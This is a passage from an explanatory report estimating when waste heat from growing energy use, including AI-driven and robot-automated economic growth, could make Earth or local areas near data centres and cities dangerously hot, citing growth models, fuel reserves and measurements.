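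Land warms more than the ocean mainly because it is drier. At sea, much of the extra energy evaporates water instead of raising the temperature, while land often has too little water for this. Winds also tend to even out the total energy of the air near the surface over land and sea, which includes both its heat and the energy stored in its water vapour. When the ocean warms, the air above it gains more vapour than the air over land does, so the land air has to warm more to reach the same total energy. In Giani and colleagues' worked example, 2 °C of warming at sea produces 2.9 °C on land.

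At that average land-to-ocean warming ratio of 1.4, a final global warming of 11.8 °C would warm the land by nearly 15 °C and the oceans by between 10 and 11 °C. The extra heat on land would be mostly dry. Wet-bulb temperature depends on both heat and humidity, so peak wet-bulb temperatures on land should rise about as much as those over nearby seas, at least in the tropics, where winds even out the energy most effectively.

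These figures assume that the extra heat is spread fairly evenly over the planet, as the heat trapped by carbon dioxide is. Machines would probably release most of their heat on land. If all 7,000 TW were released there, the continents would receive about 47 watts per square metre. In the models that Giani and colleagues studied, winds quickly carry about 80 percent of any extra heat over land out to sea, and land sheds roughly one watt per square metre for each degree it warms. The remaining heat would warm the continents by about 9 °C within months, before the sea had warmed much.

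The seasons give a rough check on this number. The middle of North America absorbs about 250 watts per square metre more sunlight in midsummer than in midwinter, and July there is about 35 °C warmer than January. At that rate, 47 watts per square metre would add 6 or 7 °C.

People on land might not get the decade of milder warming that the global average suggests. Sudden warming of 9 °C would cause severe dry heatwaves and crop failures. It would raise the most humid wet-bulb peaks by only about 2 °C at first, because a cool sea would supply little extra vapour, but deadly humid heat would follow as the sea warmed.

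### Power that doubles every year

An economy that grew fast enough to reach 7,000 TW would probably keep growing. If power use doubles every year, warming lags well behind it, because most of the heat has been released in the last few years and the ocean is still absorbing it.

For steady growth at a rate r, the two-layer model gives

T = (Q/λ) × [0.541/(1 + 4.6r) + 0.459/(1 + 333r)].

If power doubles every year, r = 0.69 and the bracket equals 0.13, so at any moment the surface has warmed by only 13 percent of what the current power would eventually cause. Power was at 13 percent of its current level about three doublings ago, so temperature lags power by about three years.

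Starting from today's 20 TW, power use would pass 7,000 TW after eight and a half years, when waste heat would have warmed the planet by about 1.5 °C. The warming would reach 3 °C one year later, 6 °C two years later and 12 °C three years later, when the machines would be using 56,000 TW.

Measured warming would be a poor warning in such an economy. If people stopped the growth when waste heat had caused 1.5 °C of warming, but kept the existing machines running, the planet would eventually warm by nearly 12 °C in total. To prevent that, they would have to switch off most of the machines.

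Slower growth produces a longer lag in years but a smaller gap in temperature. At 2 percent a year, close to the recent growth of world energy use, temperature runs about 30 years behind power, but the surface has reached 56 percent of the warming that the current power would eventually cause. Chtirkova studied a forcing that rises linearly and found that temperature falls further behind for many centuries. The heat keeps reaching deeper water, so the planet behaves as if its heat capacity were growing.

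### The energy needed to boil the oceans

"Boiling the oceans" can mean heating all seawater to 100 °C or turning it into steam, and the two require very different amounts of energy.

Sloan and colleagues studied what could kill all life on Earth, including tardigrades, tiny animals that survive extreme heat, cold and radiation. They calculated that warming the oceans by 100 °C would take 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules. Seawater averages about 4 °C, so heating it to 100 °C would take slightly less, around 5.4 × 10²⁶ joules. *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (2026), a study of which parts of galaxies could support life, uses 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules as the energy needed to boil Earth's oceans, but that amount would leave them hot and almost entirely liquid.

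Vaporizing the water takes about six times as much energy as heating it to the boiling point. A kilogram of water at 100 °C needs another 2.26 million joules to become steam. *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth* (Citron and Stewart, 2022) gives the ocean's mass as 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, so vaporizing all of it would take 3.2 × 10²⁷ joules. Heating and vaporizing it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules in total.

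This total barely depends on the temperature at which the water evaporates. Hotter water needs less energy to become steam but more to reach that temperature, and the two changes largely cancel. Studies of giant asteroid impacts need larger figures because the impact energy also heats the steam to the temperature of condensing rock vapour, as *Creation and Evolution of Impact-generated Reduced Atmospheres of Early Earth* (2020) explains.

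The table shows how long warming would take at three rates of net heating, which is the heat left after subtracting what the planet radiates to space.

| Net heating | Time to bring the ocean to 100 °C | Time to heat and vaporize it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ W (100,000 TW) | 170 years | 1,200 years |
| 10¹⁸ W | 17 years | 120 years |
| 10²⁰ W | 2 months | about 1 year |

Even the first row requires roughly 120,000 TW, which is about as much power as Earth absorbs from the Sun and 6,000 times what people use now. Of this, 100,000 TW is net heating, and the other 20,000 TW or so replaces the heat that a steam-filled atmosphere can still radiate.

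A runaway greenhouse only just over its limit would be far slower. With 1,000 TW of net heating, vaporizing the oceans would take about 120,000 years. Waste heat of 7,000 TW would most likely never vaporize them, because the planet would reach a new energy balance at around 12 °C of warming.

Sloan and colleagues suggest that a runaway greenhouse might lower their energy threshold by a factor of about 100. An outside event might then need to supply less energy if sunlight provided the rest, but the water would still have to absorb the same total.

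### Why the oceans would evaporate from the top

Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the air above it, which at sea level happens at 100 °C. As an ocean evaporates, its vapour adds to that pressure.

The sea surface would not boil, however hot it became, because the air would keep the total pressure higher than the vapour pressure. With the surface at 100 °C, for example, the atmosphere would contain one bar of vapour and one bar of air (a bar is about the pressure of today's air), and water under two bars boils at 120 °C. At 120 °C the vapour alone would exert two bars, which would bring the total to three and raise the boiling point to 134 °C. Deeper water would be even less likely to boil, because every 10 metres of depth adds another bar.

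The ocean would therefore shrink from the top. According to Chaverot and colleagues, evaporating all of it would produce a vapour pressure of 273 bars. *Volatile-Rich Earth-Mass Planets in the Habitable Zone*, a study of planets with very deep oceans, calls vaporization self-limiting because, if the steam atmosphere is in balance with starlight at a surface temperature below 374 °C, water condenses out of it and leaves a hot ocean underneath.

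The deep sea could stay cool long after the surface had become scalding, because machines on land would heat the ocean from above and warm water floats on cold. Sloan and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound partly because most of the heat would stay in the upper ocean, leaving animals at the bottom unharmed.

Life near the surface would have no such protection. Citron and Stewart describe a stricter test for early life, in which an impact vaporizes only the top 200 metres of the ocean, where there is enough light for photosynthesis. That would take about 2 × 10²⁶ joules, a twentieth of the energy needed to vaporize the whole ocean.

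### Whether Earth holds enough fuel

Fossil fuels could not supply an economy with 7,000 TW for long. Nachtrieb and Smith list the world's remaining resources, counting much more than companies could profitably extract today. The table compares them with the 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules needed to heat and vaporize the oceans.

| Fuel | Energy | Time it would last at 7,000 TW | Share of the boiling energy |
|---|---|---|---|
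| Coal | 5.8 × 10²³ J | 2.6 years | 1/6,400 |
| Oil and gas | 6.1 × 10²² J | 3 months | 1/61,000 |
| Uranium in today's reactors | 5.6 × 10²¹ J | 9 days | 1/660,000 |
| Deuterium in seawater | 1.6 × 10³¹ J | 70 million years | 4,300 times as much |

Waste heat from burning all the coal, oil and gas at that rate would warm the planet by about 3 °C before the fuel ran out. The surface would then start to lose that heat, but the carbon dioxide would remain and cause much more warming.

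Fission could supply more energy than the table implies. Most of today's reactors use little more than the 0.7 percent of natural uranium that splits easily. Breeder reactors convert the rest into usable fuel, and complete fission of the same uranium would release about 9 × 10²³ joules, enough for four years at 7,000 TW. Seawater contains roughly 4.5 billion tonnes more, which would release a tenth of the boiling energy. Ordinary continental rock contains a few parts per million of uranium and thorium, which would yield about 10³¹ joules in total, but extracting them would require processing whole mountain ranges.

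Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is easier to collect because it is already in the sea. Nachtrieb and Smith multiply 33 grams per cubic metre of seawater by the ocean's volume, 1.386 billion cubic kilometres, to get 2.27 × 10¹⁹ moles, or about 46 trillion tonnes. In the full chain of fusion reactions, six deuterium nuclei release 43.2 million electronvolts, or 694 billion joules per mole of deuterium. The ocean's deuterium would therefore release 1.58 × 10³¹ joules. If reactors could not burn the helium-3 that the chain produces, the total would be about a third lower.

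Fusing the deuterium in a litre of seawater could release enough energy to boil away more than 4,000 litres. In a 2022 laser experiment, fusion released more energy than the laser light that started it, but companies are still developing commercial plants. If they succeed, a shortage of fuel will not prevent an economy from using enough power to heat Earth to lethal temperatures or evaporate the oceans.

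Nachtrieb and Smith overlook this connection when they simulate growing energy demand. In their simulation, fusion and solar power keep up with demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200. Fusing the first 1/4,000 of that deuterium would release enough heat to vaporize the ocean it came from.

People would die long before the oceans boiled away. If power doubled every year from 20 TW, the planet would pass 12 °C of warming after about eleven and a half years. By then, the machines would have released less than a thousandth of the energy needed to boil the oceans away. They would have released enough to heat all the seawater to 100 °C after 19 years, and enough to vaporize it after 22.

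## How soon growing energy use could reach lethal levels

World energy use has never come close to doubling in a year. It grew by an average of 2.07 percent a year between 1965 and 2020 (Abbot and Malani 2025, *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*), a rate that doubles it about every 34 years. At that rate, lethal waste heat is centuries away. Forecasts that it will arrive within a human lifetime assume that AI will make energy use grow many times faster.

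### The arithmetic of doubling

If power use grows at a steady rate r, it reaches P_now × e^(rt) after t years. Setting this equal to the lethal power and solving for t gives

t = ln(P_lethal / P_now) / r,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from today's 20 TW to 7,000 TW, the bottom of the lethal power range, means multiplying power by 350, and ln 350 is 5.9. Going to 20,000 TW, the top of the range, means multiplying it by 1,000, and ln 1,000 is 6.9. The range is therefore 8.5 to 10 doublings away.

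At 2 percent a year, those doublings take about 290 to 345 years. At 15 percent, they take 39 to 46 years, or about three years more if growth compounds annually instead of continuously. If power doubles every year, r is 0.69 and the doublings take 8.5 to 10 years.

The growth rate matters far more than the exact threshold, because the time left is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate but increases only with the logarithm of the threshold. If people could survive twice as much heat as the estimates suggest, the lethal date would be later by 35 years at 2 percent growth and by less than five years at 15 percent. Raising the growth rate from 2 to 15 percent would make the date 250 to 300 years earlier.

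Growth is rarely steady, but the formula still works if the growth rates of successive years are added up. Power reaches the lethal range when the sum is between 5.9 and 6.9. A boom would bring that date close only if it lasted for decades. Twenty years of growth at 15 percent add 3.0, about half of what is needed to reach 7,000 TW. If growth then fell back to 2 percent, the other half would take more than 140 years.

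### What past growth implies

Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* uses the same formula to estimate how long an Earth-like planet stays habitable if its civilization's energy use keeps growing. It finds that growth of about 1 percent a year ends habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth. That growth has already begun on Earth, and at 1 percent a year, energy use would take another 590 to 690 years to rise from 20 TW to the lethal range.

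In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy assumes that energy use grows 2.3 percent a year, which is close to the historical rate and convenient because it multiplies use by ten each century. Starting from 18 TW, energy use would reach about 100 TW in 2100 and 1,000 TW in 2200, then pass 7,000 TW around 2285 and 20,000 TW around 2330. Murphy calculates that Earth's surface would reach 100 °C in just over 400 years.

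Murphy uses the calculation to show that extrapolating past growth soon leads to absurd results, and doesn't expect them to happen. Murphy expects energy growth to end much earlier, because population will not keep rising for centuries and most of the past growth came from fossil fuels, which people can burn only once. The growth rate has also been falling for about 50 years.

Global electricity demand rose by 3 percent in 2025, about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). Total energy use therefore grew by about 1.3 percent. At that rate, it would reach the lethal range in 450 to 530 years, though one year's growth is weak evidence for a trend lasting centuries.

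Abbot and Malani wrote their paper partly as a reply to Murphy. They start from an identity: power use equals the number of people, times income per person, divided by the income that each watt produces. In growth rates, the record from 1965 to 2020 is

1.54% (population) + 1.73% (income per person) − 1.20% (productivity of power) = 2.07%.

In the main population forecasts, growth falls to zero within decades and then turns negative. If population held steady while income per person and energy use per unit of income kept changing at the same rates, power use would grow by 0.53 percent a year and reach the lethal range in 1,100 to 1,300 years. Abbot and Malani give 1,500 to 2,000 years until a runaway greenhouse, although their formula yields about 1,300 to 1,400 with the same inputs. If growth in income per person also slowed to 1.2 percent, power use would stop growing.

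In the fuller model, innovation depends on population size. Depending on which plausible assumptions are used, waste heat either stops growth within a few hundred years or never stops it. All forecasts of this kind warrant caution, because their results depend on small differences between large growth rates.

Heat could also slow the growth that causes it. In the baseline run of Curtis and Lugauer's model, waste heat lowers output per person by 19 percent in 2200, 67 percent in 2300 and 91 percent in 2400, compared with an economy that suffers no damage. Temperature levels off around 2600. These dates are probably much too early because the model overestimates how much waste heat warms the Earth.

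Their damage formula errs in the other direction, because it implies that 12 °C of warming would cut output by about 38 percent, even though that much warming would make most inhabited places deadly at times. An economy that depended on human workers would surely lose more than that, and its growth would probably stall before it reached 7,000 TW. An economy run by machines might not stall, since many machines can work in heat that would kill a person.

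### The 67-year estimate

Nachtrieb and Smith reach a much earlier date. They define a "Kelvin Limit" at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to 373 kelvins, or 100 °C, and calculate that energy use growing at 15 percent a year would reach it in 67 years. Their formula is

t = k/r, with k = ln{ (S/D) × [(T₂/T₀)⁴ − 1] }.

Here S is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 3.8 million exajoules a year, and D is present energy use, 633 exajoules. T₂ is the final temperature, 373 kelvins, and T₀ is the starting temperature. They report a k of 10.0 but no value for T₀.

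A k of 10.0 is consistent with a starting temperature of 255 kelvins, which makes the bracket 3.58. Multiplying that by S/D, about 6,050, gives 21,700, whose logarithm is 9.98. But 255 kelvins is the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, while 373 kelvins is a temperature at the ground. If the starting temperature is instead today's ground average of 288 kelvins, the bracket is 1.81, k is 9.3 and the date is 62 years away.

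The apparent mix-up roughly doubles the power needed, from 220,000 to 434,000 TW, but delays the date by less than five years. The formula also leaves out water vapour and clouds, and including them would bring the date forward again.

The end point makes a larger difference. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) calls 67 years an upper bound because people would die long before the surface reached 100 °C. With the same starting power and growth rate, energy use would reach the bottom of the lethal range in 39 years and the top in 46.

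Nachtrieb and Smith measure growth in data centres' energy use, which has averaged 12.7 percent a year since 2015 and 15 percent over the last five years. But their starting figure of 633 exajoules covers all the world's energy, including the fuel for cars, furnaces and home heating. Nothing in the data shows those uses growing at anything like 15 percent. DSHR's Blog mistakes the 633 exajoules for demand from data centres alone and concludes that the real total must be growing even faster. Starting from the much smaller demand of data centres would instead make the projected date of lethal warming later.

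The computer simulation seems to handle the difference in growth rates better than the simple formula does. In the simulation, AI's energy use grows by 15 percent a year and all other use by 2 percent, and the ocean's deuterium runs out in 2200. The formula applies 15 percent growth to all energy use, which would exhaust the deuterium around 2170. If only AI's demand grows that fast, starting from its actual size, the deuterium lasts until about 2210, which is closer to the simulated date.

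### Starting from data centres alone

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up 17 percent from about 415 in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). That is an average of 0.055 TW, or about 0.3 percent of world energy use. This use would have to double 17 times to reach 7,000 TW, and 18.5 times to reach 20,000 TW.

At 15 percent a year, that would take 78 to 85 years, so data centres would enter the lethal range shortly after 2100. The rest of the world's energy use barely affects the result, because if it grew by 2 percent a year, it would reach only about 100 TW by then. Data centres would use more energy than everything else combined from about 2070.

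Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI to match the rest of the world's *electricity* use by about 2050. But at their own growth rates, this would happen later, in the second half of the 2050s, because other demand would also be growing.

An earlier calculation about computing uses a different method and gives a similar date. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, describes a working paper in which the astronomer Greg Laughlin and colleagues estimated that computers used about one five-millionth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. They projected that computing would need all of it in roughly a century. At the implied growth rate of about 15 percent a year, computing would reach the lethal range about 10 to 20 years earlier.

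The arithmetic is much more certain than how long 15 percent growth will last. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that rate for only six years, from 2024 to 2030. The agency's newer outlook projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies growth of 14 percent a year from 2025. Demand from AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent in 2025, but the IEA expects growth to average about 25 percent a year through 2030, tripling demand. If demand from all data centres somehow grew by 50 percent a year, it would reach the lethal range in about 30 years.

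Zhu and Zhu (2026) warn in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* of ecological collapse much sooner, within 6.5 years. They calculate how much heat would warm the planet by another 0.3 °C, to the widely used limit of 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, and divide it by the heat Earth now gains each year, which they call "un-emitted waste heat".

Nearly all of that heat is sunlight trapped by greenhouse gases. By their figures, Earth is gaining about 690 TW, roughly 35 times the power people use. Human waste heat alone would take more than 200 years to add the same amount of heat, even if none escaped to space.

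Zhu and Zhu also suggest that heat from AI could shorten the time until Earth warms by 1.5 °C to four or five years. Computers would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW over that period, at least ten times what humanity uses now. Warming of 1.5 °C is a threshold for climate policy, far below the warming that would make most inhabited places deadly.

### Robots that build robots

Growth could be much faster if AI removed the limit that population sets on production. A company has little reason to build a factory that nobody can staff, and a country can't manufacture more workers. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do all human cognitive work could also control robots, and that factories could then produce their own workforce. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself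 in six weeks.

Binder used US government tables for 2017 to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. The tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. In the calculation, Binder replaced human workers with robots and computer chips, then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together.

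Output doubled roughly every year. With construction delays, it still doubled in well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

Energy would grow more slowly at first, because power stations require a lot of capital and the world already has many of them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. If all energy use followed that schedule and then doubled every year, it would enter the lethal range about 12 years after AI became able to do the work, and pass the top of that range after 14.

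Those years of annual doubling rely heavily on fossil fuels. Coal, oil and gas could in principle power the economy up to 7,000 TW, using up about half of the resources that Nachtrieb and Smith list, but their carbon dioxide would also heat the planet severely. Binder estimates that an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years to double. It would need 19 to 22 years to reach the lethal range.

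Physical output could rise a long way before robots are ready. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a first stage in which AI directs human workers. They guess that workers could become twice as productive, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that twice as many people could do manual work. Together these changes could raise output about tenfold within a few years. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach 200 TW, completing more than three of the 8.5 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar expect self-replicating robot factories to follow, and eventually nanotechnology, with physical labour doubling in days or weeks.

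Binder tested whether energy supply could keep up with growth that fast in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026). The key quantity is the energy payback time, which is how long a power system must run to produce the energy used to build it. An economy that gets all its power from one kind of system can't keep growing faster than that system can produce the energy needed to build copies of itself. Today's solar installations have a payback time of about a year, mostly because manufacturers build them to last for decades.

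Binder instead designed a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, coated with light-absorbing crystals called perovskites and stapled to the ground. It would last one year. With batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Binder estimated a doubling time of between ten days and a month after including the energy to build the factories and delays in moving materials between them.

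From today's solar output of 0.3 TW, growth at that pace would cover all the world's land in five to fourteen months. Binder presents the doubling time as a limit set by energy alone. Robots and computer chips need long supply chains and might well take longer to double. The design also depends on solar cells and catalysts that nobody has yet made to last a year at large scale.

All these schedules start when AI can do the necessary work, and Binder leaves open whether that happens in 2030 or 2050. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, calls it "quite plausible" that AI systems will improve very rapidly once they can do all AI research, possibly within a few years. But better AI systems would still need robots, factories and power stations before they could release more heat, so the industrial schedule could begin no earlier than the date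 AI research is automated.

### What could slow the growth

The present boom shows that demand for AI software can grow faster than the infrastructure needed to run it. A data centre can open in two to three years, but the IEA notes that power stations and grids take longer. Companies are short of grid connections, transformers, gas turbines and chips, and the IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027. Only about a fifth of American projects to generate power from gas at data centres have begun clearing land or building.

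Money would also become a limit. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects about 75 percent more in 2026, or about $700 billion. Gross world product was about $209 trillion in 2025, according to an International Monetary Fund figure quoted on DSHR's Blog. From there, investment could double only about eight times before it equalled everything the world produces, but data centres' power use would have to double 17 times to reach the lethal range. That could not happen unless each watt became hundreds of times cheaper to install or the whole economy grew as well.

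Binder's automated economy would avoid both limits, since robots could build the power stations and most of the output would go into further growth. The shortages of 2026 are therefore weak evidence against it. The IEA's estimate that faster economic growth from AI would raise energy demand by only 1 to 4 percent in 2035 is also weak evidence, because it assumes an economy that still depends on people and covers only productivity gains there.

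A few jobs that machines can't do would limit growth more than Binder suggests. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and that AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. But twentyfold growth from today would raise power use to only 400 TW. Power use could reach 7,000 TW with the same workforce only if people were needed for no more than one task in 350.

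It is also unclear what so much production would be for. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Even at twenty times, power use would be far below the lethal range. Reaching that range would take another four or five doublings, which would have to serve some other purpose, such as weapons, computing or growth for its own sake.

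Those last doublings also need a different source of power. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would produce about 6,000 TW, slightly less than the bottom of the lethal range. Materials would run short earlier, with known reserves of iodine and caesium lasting only until about 100 TW and tin until roughly 1,000 TW. Binder expects copper to become scarce only when panels cover most of the land, but the article's figures imply that panels would use up all known copper resources at about 1,700 TW, when they covered little more than a quarter of the land. Engineers could replace much of the copper with aluminium and extract iodine from seawater, but the amount of land would still limit how much power the panels could produce.

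Solar power on Earth would run out of room just before reaching lethal levels, so going further would take nuclear power or power from space. Binder chose solar power for the fast-growth design partly because nuclear plants take so long to build, and expects fusion plants to be slower still. The doubling time of weeks therefore applies to solar power on Earth, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for nuclear power or power from space.

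This is an example of Epoch AI's complaint that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology precisely, state what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and then estimate the time and resources needed. Binder's solar design is the only public example it could think of.

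Even a sound design for a technology doesn't show when it will be built. Epoch AI mentions that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. A forum user who shared Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

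Governments and voters could also refuse to allow this growth. The IEA reports that communities increasingly oppose data centres because of electricity prices and the environment. In the same interview, published as Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argued that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation, and that competition would make restraint unstable because a country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them. This is a good reason to doubt that local bans would stop the growth. It is a weaker argument against an international limit on total heat, which could still allow more than hundredfold growth.

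Past growth curves give some reason to expect a slowdown, but they can't be used to predict when it will come. Growth towards a ceiling often follows a logistic curve, on which the growth rate is r × (1 − P/K), where r is the growth rate without a ceiling, P is current power use and K is the ceiling. Suppose that data centres' power use would grow by 15 percent a year without a ceiling. It would now be growing by 14.2 percent a year if the ceiling were 1 TW, and by 15.0 percent if the ceiling were 10,000 TW. This difference is much smaller than the ordinary variation from year to year, so today's growth rate is almost no help in estimating the ceiling.

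Exponential growth can slow abruptly, as it did in computer storage. The amount of data that fits on a given area of hard disk grew by about 39 percent a year through the 2000s, according to National Academies figures that a reader posted on DSHR's Blog. From 2009 to 2018 it grew by about 7.6 percent a year, which lengthened its doubling time from two years to more than nine. Extrapolating the earlier rate for another decade would have overestimated disk density about thirteenfold.

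### Dates for each growth assumption

The table gives the time until power use enters and leaves the lethal range of 7,000 to 20,000 TW. The temperature would lag behind power use by about three years if power doubled annually and 30 years if it grew 2 percent a year. Murphy, and Nachtrieb and Smith, used their growth rates to show where exponential growth leads, so the times in the table are not predictions.

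Slow growth rates have better historical support than fast ones. Fast growth depends on AI that can run an entire industrial economy, and on new sources of power once solar panels cover the land.

| Growth assumption | Who uses it | Time to lethal range | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy, 0.53% a year | Abbot and Malani, if population stops growing | 1,100–1,300 years | 3130–3330 |
| All energy, 1% | *Waste Heat and Habitability* | 590–690 years | 2610–2720 |
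| All energy, 1.3% | Actual growth in 2025, from Bloomberg's report | 450–530 years | 2475–2555 |
| All energy, 2% | Roughly the average for 1965–2020 | 290–345 years | 2320–2370 |
| All energy, 2.3% | Murphy, as an illustration | 255–300 years | 2280–2330 |
| Data centres only, 15% | The IEA, but only for 2024–2030 | 78–85 years | 2103–2110 |
| All energy, 15% | Nachtrieb and Smith | 39–46 years | 2065–2072 |
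| Automated economy, doubling every two years after a slow start | Binder, without fossil fuels | 19–22 years | Counted from full automation |
| Automated economy, doubling every year after a slow start | Binder, with present methods | 12–14 years | Counted from full automation |
| All energy, doubling every year from now | Nobody cited here; a simple limiting case | 8.5–10 years | 2034–2036 |
| Minimal solar power, doubling in 10–30 days | *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, as an upper limit on speed | 5–14 months to about 6,000 TW, then no land left | Counted from full automation |

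## Local heating around data centres, cities and industry

Those dates come from global energy totals, but machines release their heat in particular places. A region packed with data centres or factories could become too hot to live in before the global average temperature rises much.

### Heat per square metre

Anthropogenic heat flux, the heat people release per unit of area, depends heavily on the area chosen. It averages 0.04 watts per square metre over the whole planet. A Japanese government estimate in The Japan Times' *Human activity responsible for half of heat island effect* (2002) put it at 51.5 for the 23 central wards of Tokyo, about 1,300 times as much. Buildings gave off 47 percent of that heat and cars 21 percent.

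*Impact of anthropogenic heat on urban climate in Tokyo* (Ichinose, Shimodozono and Hanaki, 1999) mapped the heat the city released in 1989. It combined records of building type and height at points 25 metres apart with the energy each kind of business used per square metre of floor. Parts of the business district released more than 400 watts per square metre in the daytime. The highest value was 1,590 watts per square metre, at nine o'clock on a winter morning, in a cell about 250 metres wide in Shinjuku. Two 48-storey office towers and a 47-storey hotel there together released about 100 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. Half of this was for hot water, some of which carried its heat into the sewers, so the air received less heat than the map shows.

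*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026) compares eight newer maps that cover the whole world. Most start from national energy statistics and distribute the heat according to population, night-time lights or both. Cell size makes a large difference. Flanner's map, with cells half a degree wide, has a maximum of 48 watts per square metre in New York, while one with 500-metre cells gives 406 for the same city.

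The maps show the same regions releasing the most heat, but they can be very inaccurate for a single city. For the centre of Singapore, two give about 25 watts per square metre and three give between 125 and 210. A local survey found 113 in a commercial district at its busiest hour, so the three higher figures are probably overestimates.

| Place | Watts per m² | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whole planet | 0.04 | *Waste Heat and Habitability* |
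| Sheffield's built-up and industrial land, 1952 | 19 | Li and colleagues |
| Tokyo's 23 wards | 51.5 | The Japan Times |
| Central London | 58–124 | Li and colleagues |
| Tokyo's business district, daytime | Over 400 | Ichinose and colleagues |
| One cell in Shinjuku, winter morning | 1,590 | Ichinose and colleagues |
| One data-centre building in Phoenix, Arizona | Up to 6,000 | Li and colleagues |

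### How much this heat warms a city

In 1878 a writer named Eaton estimated from coal consumption that London released about 12 watts per square metre. Eaton calculated that the city would warm by 1.2 °C an hour if all that heat stayed in the lowest 30 metres of air. At that rate, it would be about 30 °C hotter than the countryside after a day. Real cities are only a few degrees warmer, because the air in the streets keeps mixing with cooler air above.

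Li and colleagues describe this mixing with the same kind of equation that climate scientists use for the planet. Street air loses heat to the air above and the surfaces around it, typically about 100 watts per square metre more for each degree it warms. The planet as a whole loses just 1.16 watts per square metre more per degree, because it can lose heat only to space. An extra watt per square metre therefore warms a city by roughly 0.01 °C, but would eventually warm the planet by almost 0.9 °C if added across the whole Earth.

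Computer models of cities give similar results. Across 42 modelling studies, Li and colleagues found a median warming of 0.017 °C per watt of waste heat per square metre, with the middle half of the studies between 0.008 and 0.029 °C. The warming was much stronger at night, when the air mixes less. In summer the median was 0.007 °C by day and 0.040 °C by night. At the overall median, the waste heat from Tokyo's 23 wards would warm them by about 0.9 °C.

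Direct measurements are rare because it is hard to separate the effect of waste heat from that of weather and hot pavements. One Japanese team did this by comparing weekdays with weekends. In the commercial districts of Tokyo and Osaka, heat release fell by about half at weekends, while in nearby residential districts it hardly changed. On calm, clear days, the commercial districts cooled relative to the residential ones by about 0.01 °C for each watt per square metre drop in heat release, which agrees well with the models.

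Estimates for Tokyo vary. Ichinose and colleagues simulated halving the city's energy use for hot water and eliminating its energy use for cooling, and found that the air would cool by at most 0.5 °C. *Numerical Study on the Effect of Buildings* (2006) cites a later estimate that air conditioners alone warmed the business area by 1 to 2 °C on weekdays. The two results may differ partly because Ichinose and colleagues' model released all the heat at ground level and left out the streets between buildings. Li and colleagues report that where a model releases heat can change the simulated warming by up to a factor of ten.

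Air conditioning also creates a feedback loop, because warmer streets make people cool their buildings more, which heats the streets further. A study of Osaka that Li and colleagues cite found that this feedback added roughly 10 percent to the warming in commercial areas and 25 percent in residential ones.

### Air temperatures near data centres

A data-centre campus releases much less heat per square metre than its buildings do, because much of the site is open ground, roads and electrical equipment. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) lists Meta and Google campuses in Nebraska that each cover about 3.6 square kilometres. If a campus of that size drew one gigawatt, it would release about 275 watts per square metre, less than a twentieth of the Phoenix building's figure.

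Researchers in Phoenix have measured how much data centres warm the air around them. They drove cars fitted with temperature sensors around four sites between June and October 2025, according to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). The sites ranged from a single 36-megawatt building to a 169-megawatt campus. Several cars measured the air temperature upwind and downwind at the same time, so changes in the weather affected both readings equally.

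The air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and up to 2.2 °C warmer. The difference was detectable up to about 500 metres from the edge of a site. Some of the extra heat may have come from sun-heated roofs and car parks, since the air crossed those too. The study covered only four sites in one hot, dry city, but the warming it measured is about what the exhaust alone should produce.

Suppose a site releases 100 megawatts of heat into a stream of air 300 metres wide and 100 metres deep, moving at 3 metres per second. Each second, 90,000 cubic metres of air pass by. Warming a cubic metre of air by 1 °C takes about 1,200 joules, so the site would warm the stream by roughly 0.9 °C.

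### The satellite study

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. It uses satellite measurements of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024 around 8,472 data centres outside dense urban areas. For each site, it compares the temperature after the data centre opened with the average for the five years before.

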